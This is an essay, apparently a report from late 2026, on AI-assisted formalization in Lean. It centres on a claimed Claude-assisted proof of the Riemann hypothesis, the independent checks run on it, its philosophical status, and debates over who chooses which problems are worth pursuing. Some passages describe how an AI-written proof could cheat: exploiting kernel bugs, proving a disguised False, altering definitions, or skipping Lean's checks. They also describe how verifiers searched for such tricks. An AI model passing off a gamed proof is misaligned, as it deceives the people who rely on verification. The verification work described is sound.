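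Building the project from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. If all the cores were busy throughout, that would be:

5.87 hours × 96 ≈ 560 processor-hours

This is about a ninth of what Flyspeck's longest calculation needed in 2014. The memory is a bigger obstacle, since few mathematicians own a machine with that much. The Next Web reports that Buzzard found the project takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. It has about six times as many lines, so each line takes roughly three times as long on average.

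Keeping the proof working with new versions of Lean takes further work. By Claude's count, updating from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching Mathlib changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair. Someone who only wants to know that the theorem is true can stay with the old version, but anyone who wants to build on the proof has to keep making such repairs or use Claude's files only as a reference for a cleaner version.

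Buzzard's check is the main independent evidence about the proof. Anthropic lent him the machine, and he compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it. He knew about Lean's soundness bugs and looked for signs of cheating. The Next Web reports that he had an agent list every line in the project that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it listed and found that they defined a convenience tactic. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely, since the code plainly develops the mathematics that the proof needs. Anthropic has published the code, so others with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

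None of this confirms how the proof came about. Anthropic is the source for the eleven days, the number of tokens and the small amount of human help. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, and Anthropic hasn't independently verified the mathematical claims in them. DAPLab gives the same account, but Peng belongs to both organizations. The broad outline is believable, since no team of people could have written 13 million lines of Lean in that time. But a few well-placed hints from a number theorist would leave no trace in the code, so readers have to take Anthropic's word that people gave so little direction.

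### What smaller runs cost

The Next Web calculated that six billion tokens would cost 300,000 dollars at Claude Fable 5.1's list price of 50 dollars per million output tokens. This is only a rough guide, because it leaves out the text that the agents read, which developers also charge for, and because Anthropic's own costs are lower than its prices. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant of one million pounds, wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than that.

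In a much smaller project, Anthropic's researchers used agents to formalize Ivan Vinogradov's 1937 theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked through Prove2Me on three personal Claude Max subscriptions and finished in three days. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people with ordinary subscriptions will be able to formalize major results together. The company sells those subscriptions and has published few details of this run, but Chen and colleagues report similar projects by users of the platform.

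In the largest of these, six agents on two subscriptions formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, which choose between options with uncertain rewards. The agents wrote 151,000 lines in 13 days, and Chen and colleagues put the cost at 400 dollars. They compare this with an earlier project in which another team used some 30,000 agents to formalize a combinatorics textbook in 130,000 lines, at an estimated cost of 100,000 dollars. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a subscription has a flat price however much computing it uses, while the earlier estimate includes the price of every token. The newer project also had better models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much of the improvement came from their platform.

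Users of Prove2Me can have their agents write the Lean, but the platform requires whoever starts a project to confirm the goal, the definitions and the main lemmas. The goal for Vinogradov's theorem takes a minute to read, but confirming a textbook means comparing many pages of definitions and theorems with the original. The subscription price doesn't include that person's time.

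## What has been established when a proof is checked that no one has read?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and came with a four-page note but no paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Nobody had read it, and Alpöge wrote that he hadn't yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

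### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Mathematicians estimate how many there are below x by taking the area under the curve 1/ln t up to x. Below a trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never exceeds some constant times √x · ln x. When x is a trillion, √x is a million.

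Bernhard Riemann arrived at his hypothesis in 1859 by studying the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which he extended to complex numbers s. The points where this function is zero determine the error in the estimate of how many primes there are up to x. A zero with real part 0.9 would eventually cause errors of about x to the power 0.9, far larger than √x. Riemann's hypothesis is that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed in 2021 that trillions of zeros have real part 1/2. But there are infinitely many zeros, so no such calculation can prove the hypothesis.

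### What Alpöge released, and who did what

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. According to the note, a written version would be absurdly long, and a page count was given. On 23 November Alpöge admitted that this had been a joke and apologized, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Lean code isn't in doubt, but its length is a poor guide to how long a written proof has to be.

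*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note. Alpöge writes that the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, which concerns equations modulo a prime p. The counterpart implies, for example, that the number of solutions to y² = x³ + x + 1 differs from p by at most 2√p, except for a few primes. Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that is zero, with high multiplicity, at every x that belongs to a solution. For instance, (x − 2)³ is zero at 2 with multiplicity 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if each such x is a zero of multiplicity m, there are at most D/m of them.

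Derivatives show whether a zero has high multiplicity, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge says that he and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of length √X to study the prime powers up to X, so the chain would have a million links if X were a trillion.

Alpöge says he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simplified setting, and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the primes. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote, he says he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. He adds that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The note's timeline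 runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

Only Alpöge and his employer, Anthropic, know how the work went, and the company gains from an account that credits Claude. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though Alpöge rejects any cynical reading of the timing. He probably did more than write a prompt. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts months of expert-guided work by Alpöge with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

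### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had listed on Xena four questions to ask about any theorem "checked in Lean", especially if an AI system wrote the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them one by one on 21 November.

| Question | What could go wrong | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
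| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | The code proves some other theorem | The statement is Mathlib's own, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | The proof is broken or unfinished | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | The project has quietly changed a definition | Two tools matched the theorem to a file that imports only Mathlib |
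| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | The proof is a disguised proof of `False` | Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the export |

People had settled the formal statement before there was a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they formalized the theory of the zeta function for Mathlib, including a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Many mathematicians also use the statement's definitions, unlike the thousands of lines behind the classification of finite simple groups in Tau Ceti.

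Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming that the formal statement matched the original problem. That overlooks the earlier vetting and the joint statement.

There is also an indirect check on the meaning of the statement. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of whole numbers. If σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, the inequality says that

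σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n for every n above 5040,

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. At n = 5040 the left side is 19,344 and the right side about 19,237, so the inequality fails. At n = 10,080 the two sides are 39,312 and about 39,877. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality in Lean, and that the comparator accepted the result. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function, so a reader who distrusts Mathlib's definition of that function can read this theorem instead.

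### The checks in detail

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his results as they came in. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists what he had by the evening of the announcement:

- All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and Lean's kernel then accepted each of them again.
- The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
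- The 8,322 Mathlib files that the project used were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones.
- Nanoda accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes, on 80 processor threads.
- Con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes, on 64.
- Lean4lean accepted every file, although five calculations first ran into its default time limit.

Versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with a recent Lean release neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one type it uses. Newer versions accepted it. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland says anyone with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the comparator run.

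The communities expressed "full confidence" before every check had finished. Their statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had accepted the export. But Maier reports that some runs of that kernel on the full export, including the one inside the comparator, hadn't finished by the morning of 22 November. Buzzard said he was waiting for the comparator. The kernel runs were slow because Lean's kernel uses a single thread, and they were partly redundant because the same kernel had already accepted the proof file by file.

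Independent checkers matter more than usual here because, according to Maier, some of Alpöge's code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before a definition reaches the kernel. People do this legitimately to save time, but the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture also relied on bypassing those checks. A disguised proof of `False` would have to exploit a bug in every checker that accepted it, including con-leche and con-ron, which have formal proofs of soundness.

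Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and searched every source file for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports no errors. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per cent certain, according to Hindustan Times. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was about zero. After this many checks, Sutherland's estimate seems more accurate.

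### What else the proof covers

One of the other main theorems is the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions resemble the zeta function but give each term a weight that follows a repeating pattern, as in 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. Mathematicians use this example to compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. Con-leche's comparison tool confirmed all five theorems against statements that import only Mathlib, but only the Riemann hypothesis appears in the joint certificate.

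Many mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much larger families of functions than the Lean theorems cover, so only some of the results that assumed a form of the hypothesis are now theorems. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers always gives the right answer if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, so that guarantee is now unconditional. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved, under a broader hypothesis, that there are infinitely many primes p for which the decimal expansion of 1/p has the longest possible repeating part, as 1/7 = 0.142857… does. His result is still conditional. Alpöge expects his method to prove the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, the version Hooley needs, but he hasn't published a proof.

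The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as reported in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Under those rules, someone must publish the solution in a qualifying outlet, mathematicians must generally accept it, and at least two years must then pass before the institute considers a prize, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. By early December 2026 no journal had published a readable account of the proof.

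### Must people be able to survey a proof?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised this problem in 1979, three years after Appel and Haken proved the four color theorem with a computer. He named three features of a proof: it convinces mathematicians, they can survey it (check it from beginning to end), and they can in principle write it in a formal logic. Nobody could survey the calculations behind the four color theorem. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was changing the concept of proof. Their belief rested partly on evidence that a machine worked properly, much as a physicist's belief rests on evidence about instruments.

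Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon. Simon at first gives ordinary proofs, but later he announces that he has verified certain results by calculations too long for anyone else to follow, and his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, even if people have better reasons to trust computers.

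Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, but that surveying isn't part of what a proof is. On his view, computers provide a new way to check proofs but don't change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in the same year that ordinary proofs also depend on beliefs about the physical world. For example, anyone who multiplies two long numbers on paper trusts their memory, handwriting and attention. Tyler Burge later compared relying on a computer to relying on what a competent person tells us, which he thought could give us mathematical knowledge without making our reasons for it empirical.

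The Riemann proof was harder to follow than the proof Tymoczko discussed, but easier to check. Appel and Haken's readers could follow the argument and had to trust the computer only for its cases, while in November 2026 nobody could follow even the outline of Alpöge's proof. However, Appel and Haken's programs only reported results. Alpöge released the complete proof, so anyone can inspect any step or run a checker they wrote themselves, which Simon's colleagues couldn't do.

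If the purpose of surveying a proof is to catch mistakes, Teller's reply seems right. Mathematicians could survey every line of the proof Kempe published in 1879, but nobody exposed its error until 1890. A more recent example appeared on the same day as Alpöge's note, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The draft was unfinished, so these problems don't settle whether Masullo's ideas are sound. Still, the draft gave less assurance than code that nobody had read, even though people could read it.

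Tymoczko's complaint may also be temporary in this case. Someone who spent one minute on each of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas would need more than six years of 40-hour weeks. But on 25 November Luke Sernau, his colleagues at Anthropic and Claude published two much shorter versions, with about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. The 76,000-line version proves exactly the same five statements as the original. It is less than 0.5% of the original's length and about half as long as the formal proof of the odd order theorem. Rubinstein reports that all six kernels he ran accepted it.

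ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how the team shortened the code. Volunteers had already tried deleting code that the final theorems didn't use, but this saved at most about 8 per cent, and their reduced version never compiled. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries and repackaged it. He also replaced some steps with new arguments. Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation, and people gave direction and suggestions. The team says that no mathematician has read the new version through either.

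### Knowing that, knowing why, and being able to use the method

People can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Induction proves this in one line, since n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², but a reader of that proof may still not see why the sums are squares. A drawing of a square made of dots, with each odd number as an L-shaped layer around the previous square, shows why. It also gives the reader a method to try elsewhere, such as adding layers around a cube.

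De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, draw a similar distinction between logical proofs, which a machine can check, and intelligible proofs, which people can understand and build on. They argue that the two used to go together because nobody could write a long and intricate logical proof without first grasping the ideas. Writing in September about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, they hold that an answer without an intelligible proof doesn't really solve a problem. They also accept that an inspiring argument that may be wrong can block progress, because nobody knows what they can rely on.

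Their standard is too strict for some purposes. A mathematician whose theorem begins "assume the Riemann hypothesis" can delete those words without understanding any of Alpöge's proof. But removing the assumption is probably the smaller part of what mathematicians wanted, because almost nobody doubted the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard told the New York Times. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, thinks that an understood proof could complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. The kernel's certificate doesn't contain that dictionary, even if the code does.

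Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results of 20 November by how well people had "digested" them. A proof that the motion of a frictionless fluid can break down came with a readable paper. A similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations had a paper with a clear strategy, but it still needed proper writing. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last, with only code. Tao noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author about it.

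Rubinstein has gone furthest towards an explanation. The day after the announcement he posted a 164-page draft about the zeta function alone, written with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and a day later he had a 265-page version. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that it derives from published theorems. It leaves the main inequality unproved, reducing it to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical analysis, none of which it proves outright. It works out the simplest case in full and lists what remains to be written.

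A reader of this draft can therefore learn why the main inequality would be enough, but not yet why it holds. The Lean proof makes it very likely that the missing steps exist in some form, but it doesn't guarantee that Rubinstein's hypotheses, as he and the AI models have worded them, match what the code proves. Torres describes a paper about this danger by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one, so its acceptance is no evidence that the written proof is correct. Any explanation of the Riemann proof will need its own human readers or a separate formalization.

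Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have waited until he could explain the proof. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof he didn't fully understand, Hindustan Times reports. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right book in a library of every possible book and doesn't claim to have written it. Events since then favor Calegari, because Rubinstein's draft and Sernau's shorter versions appeared within five days, and neither would have been possible if Alpöge hadn't released the code. Conrad's objection still applies to authorship, since a mathematician who signs a proof normally vouches for its ideas.

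Alpöge has promised to write the argument up properly. He says the code "is full of garbage" and expects that most of the argument will turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. For now, AI models may be able to use the method before people can explain it. Claude has already helped rewrite the whole proof, and the new version contains some arguments that the original doesn't. If a model proves the Extended Riemann Hypothesis in the same way, Hooley's theorem will become unconditional, and number theorists will need to explain that proof too.

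## Who decides which theorems and definitions are worth pursuing?

So far, people have decided which theorems and definitions are worth pursuing, and a proof checker can't make that decision for them. Lean's kernel accepts a proof that 4,817 × 3,902 = 18,795,934 just as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ true statements of this kind for pairs of ten-digit numbers alone, and almost nobody will ever need one. A program could therefore keep generating correct theorems without producing any that a mathematician would want to read.

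The kernel is even less help with definitions, since it only confirms that they are well formed. Suppose someone calls a whole number "sevenish" if it is a multiple of 7 and its decimal digits add up to 10. The first two are 28 and 91. It is easy to prove that there are infinitely many (28, 280, 2,800 and so on) and that each leaves remainder 28 when divided by 63. Lean would accept all of this, but the definition combines two unrelated properties, and no other theorem would need it.

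### A definition that opened a subject

In some number systems, a number can split into irreducible factors in two different ways. Take all numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. Among these,

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),

and none of the four factors splits any further. Much of ordinary arithmetic relies on there being only one way to factor a number into primes. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that collapsed because unique factorization fails in a similar system.

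Ernst Kummer got around the difficulty in the 1840s by adding imaginary "ideal" factors, and in 1871 Richard Dedekind turned Kummer's idea into a definition. An ideal is a set of numbers in the system that contains the sum of any two of its members, and every multiple of each member by a number in the system. The multiples of 2 form an ideal. So do all the sums of a multiple of 2 and a multiple of 1 + √−5; call this ideal P. Let Q be the ideal built in the same way from 3 and 1 + √−5, and R the one built from 3 and 1 − √−5. Ideals can also be multiplied, and the products are:

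- P × P is the multiples of 2, and Q × R the multiples of 3.
- P × Q is the multiples of 1 + √−5, and P × R the multiples of 1 − √−5.

Both factorizations of 6 are therefore P × P × Q × R, grouped differently.

Dedekind's definition of an ideal is neither true nor false, but it is useful because every nonzero ideal in the ring of integers of a number field is a product of prime ideals in exactly one way. Kummer had used his ideal factors to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for regular prime exponents, the case that flt-regular covers, and in the 1920s Emmy Noether made ideals central to modern algebra. Dedekind revised his account of ideals for more than 20 years. Lean would just as readily accept a definition requiring only that an ideal contain the sums and differences of its members, but unique factorization would then fail.

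### What mathematicians look for

William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, took up the question of value in "On proof and progress in mathematics" (1994), where he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics rather than how they prove theorems. One of his examples was the derivative, which a student can think of as the slope of a curve, the speed at one instant, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or a rule that turns xⁿ into nxⁿ⁻¹. One formal definition covers all of these, but a student who knows only the rule will be stuck when a problem calls for the slope. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes a shorter statement of Thurston's view: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

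Tao's essay "What is good mathematics?" (2007) lists about twenty things people mean by the phrase, including elegant proofs, strong theorems, useful applications and clear exposition. He warns that a field suffers if it pursues one of these at the expense of the rest. For instance, the field may refine old results without direction, or solve a string of unrelated problems with unrelated tricks.

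His main example was Endre Szemerédi's theorem that any set containing a fixed proportion of the whole numbers, however small, has evenly spaced runs of every length, like 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured it in 1936, when it could have seemed a curiosity. Szemerédi proved it in 1975 with combinatorics, Hillel Furstenberg in 1977 with the theory of systems that change over time, and Gowers around 2000 with a form of Fourier analysis. In 2004 Ben Green and Tao drew on all of this work to show that the primes, whose proportion shrinks to zero, also contain runs of every length.

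Szemerédi's theorem scores well on links between fields, and Green and Tao's extension of it scores well on generality. The most reusable part is probably a lemma from Szemerédi's proof about splitting large networks into regular pieces, which computer scientists now use too. But his proof is notoriously intricate, and many readers think Furstenberg's proof better explains why the theorem is true. A single score would have to trade these virtues against each other.

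### Programs that judged for themselves

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 thesis at Stanford, invented concepts and rated them. It started with about 115 concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb. Some rules proposed variations on a concept, and others scored how interesting it was. These scores determined what AM worked on next. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had arrived at numbers and divisors, this rule led it to the numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes. AM had no way to prove anything, but it went on to conjecture that every number has a unique factorization into primes, and it also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture.

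After that AM ran out of good ideas. Lenat blamed his rules, which suited sets better than numbers. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that AM couldn't have worked quite as his thesis described. The same year Lenat and John Seely Brown traced much of AM's success to Lisp, the language in which it stored its concepts. A small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful mathematical function, so AM's random variations were far more likely to be good than they would have been in another notation. People had supplied much of the judgment through the rules and the language, and Lenat also watched the runs and recognized which concepts were famous.

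Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, which he began in Houston in the 1980s, was narrower and more successful. It worked on graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. The program stored a collection of graphs, computed dozens of quantities for each, and looked for inequalities that held for all of them. To avoid trivial conjectures, it kept a new bound only if the bound was sharper than every earlier one for at least one stored graph. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is at most the size of the largest group of points with no lines between them. For four points in a row, the average distance is 10/6, about 1.67, and the largest such group has 2 points. Once it had this bound, Graffiti would reject "at most that number plus one", because it is never sharper.

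Fan Chung proved the conjecture about average distance in 1988, and many other mathematicians, including Erdős, worked on Graffiti's conjectures. Randy Davila's more recent program TxGraffiti ranks inequalities by how many stored graphs make the two sides equal. With both programs, people chose which quantities to compare and which conjectures to work on.

Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, scored concepts by measures such as novelty and the simplicity of their definitions. It produced the concept of "refactorable" numbers, whose number of divisors is itself one of the divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9), and 3 is one of them. HR also conjectured that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square, which has a short proof. An odd number has only odd divisors, so if its number of divisors is one of them, that number is odd, and only squares have an odd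 number of divisors. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had published the same concept in 1990. This is mild evidence that HR's scores favor concepts people find interesting, at least in elementary number theory.

FERMAT, a system that George Tsoukalas and colleagues presented in 2025, builds concepts and conjectures from a few basic ones and scores them with short programs that a language model writes and revises. With these programs, it found more of the standard concepts of elementary number theory and finite fields than with hand-written ones. But the researchers measured success by how much known mathematics the system recovered, so the result shows agreement with choices that people made long ago.

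*A Matter of Interest* (2025), by Shubhra Mishra, Katherine Collins and colleagues, compared how interesting language models, crowdsourced participants and International Mathematical Olympiad competitors found various problems. Many models' ratings broadly matched the human ratings, but most didn't reproduce their spread. The models' reasons matched people's only weakly. Neither human group consisted of research mathematicians, but the missing spread would matter in research too. If everyone worked on the problem with the best average rating, nobody would work towards a result like Szemerédi's theorem while it still looked like a curiosity.

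### Counting citations, length and votes

Training a system requires a number to optimize, and the obvious choices go wrong in different ways. One is the number of later proofs that cite a result. By this measure, a + b = b + a is among the most valuable theorems in Mathlib and Fermat's Last Theorem is nearly worthless, because hardly anything follows from it. Yet Wiles proved it through his theorem on modular elliptic curves, which number theorists use constantly. Citation counts also depend on how authors arrange their code. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, repeats one basic lemma in hundreds of files, so each copy looks unimportant.

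Another possible measure of worth is compression, or how much a definition or theorem shortens everything else. For example, Mathlib uses one lemma about filters in place of 125. In 2026 Michael Freedman, also a Fields medalist, and colleagues argued that the mathematics people value is the small part of all valid mathematics that compresses well. Place value shows how much a few definitions can shorten what you write. With names for the twenty numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 524,288, you can write any number up to a million as a sum of at most twenty names, instead of as many as a million ones. Freedman's team found a similar pattern in Mathlib. Its entries stay about equally long however many layers of earlier definitions they rest on, but their fully expanded length grows exponentially with the number of layers.

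Short mathematics can still be unintelligible, and nobody had read Sernau's condensed version of the Riemann proof all the way through when his team released it. A system rewarded for compression could produce many more such texts.

Experts can judge which mathematics is worth pursuing, but they make mistakes. Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher in Stettin, published a book in 1844 that contained much of what students now learn as linear algebra. When he applied for a university post in 1847, the ministry asked Kummer, who was then developing his ideal factors, for an opinion. Kummer replied that the book contained good material in a deficient form, and Grassmann stayed at his school. Averaging several ratings wouldn't have helped him, because very few people had read the book. A system trained on such ratings would also learn to write what raters like to read.

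### How people chose the problems of 2026

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten problems from their own research whose solutions they hadn't yet published. This prevented models from finding the answers online and made the test resemble real work. Scientific American reports that the rules forbade human mathematical input. OpenAI nevertheless worked on the problems for a week with feedback from experts. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, asked how anyone could then judge which part was human.

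Erdős's problems were another convenient target. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes them as a curated list of more than 1,000 problems that specialists can easily understand but that take original insight to solve. Erdős chose them decades before any of the systems existed.

Competition seems to have led OpenAI to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to the company's account, quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), it heard rumors on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, then tried its internal model on all the open ones and a few others. About 10,000 cooperating agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in less than four days, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*.

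For the October release, OpenAI gave its model simple prompts on about 4,000 open problems, as Peter Woit of Columbia University writes in the blog post *Slopocalypse*. The release groups its manuscripts into 372 families of results. If each family answers one of the problems, the model succeeded on

372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 9 per cent.

Respekt's *OpenAI právě podnikla kobercový nálet na matematiku* estimates that a third of the results settle widely known conjectures and another third matter within one field. The rest are minor results or variants.

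Open problems are questions that somebody already thought worth asking, so the model's success on them is little evidence that it can choose questions. A list of open problems also leaves out work like Dedekind's, because Lean can't check whether a definition is the right one. In June more than 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. According to AFP's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), they feared that researchers would crowd into problems that suit the new tools and neglect others.

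### The dispute over the October release

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medalists signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted on his blog. It compares famous problems to lighthouses that mathematicians use to measure how well they understand the surrounding landscape. The signatories argue that solving such a problem used to be a sure sign of new insight but is only a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies now pursue the proxy for its own sake. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed.

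OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Gowers and Vakil. Martin Hairer, who signed the declaration, also joined. He writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members take no money and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

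AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It mainly asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. It asked laboratories that released results anyway to explain how they had chosen the problems and how many problems of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve. It also asked them to pay for the work of understanding the results, without directing that work.

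OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later. It said it had drawn on the group's advice, but Woit complains that it ignored the main request. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work. Its *Statements* (2026) calls the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association soon had more than 1,000 members, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*. The "vegetarians" among them refuse to work with AI companies or to write papers with chatbots, and the "vegans" don't use AI in their research at all.

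Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022 for work on phase transitions, said on French radio that he had cried so hard he woke his daughter. Revue21's *Maths et IA* quotes him as saying, "They annihilated my field of research." Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’* reports that the papers answered 16 questions he had been working on for years, and quotes a reader's reply that nobody can annihilate a field by solving its problems.

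Thurston's 1994 essay suggests that a person can also damage a field by proving theorems in it. As a young man he proved striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years people were advising students to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out", and mathematicians left it, although he thought many good questions remained. He concluded that he had given people answers when they wanted to understand the subject themselves, and that they also needed credit for proving theorems, which he called "theorem-credits". In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching others his way of thinking, and that subject grew. But he did the damage to foliations alone and over several years, and he could explain his proofs to anyone who asked.

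In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October called "Math 2.0", Tao argued that blindly optimizing problem-solving alone is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", The Indian Express reports. He thinks that failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the final solution, and that reaching goals too quickly prevents other approaches from being explored. He repeated the argument at Harvard. According to Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học*, he wants people to leave the technical search to machines and concentrate on asking new questions and explaining theorems. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports that at Stanford in the spring he had proposed judging success by whether someone can give a talk about a proof and take questions.

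Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives a lovely example of what a failed attempt can teach. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by looking at the differences between them:

- Cubes: 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Differences: 1, 7, 19, 37, 61
- Differences again: 6, 12, 18, 24
- And again: 6, 6, 6

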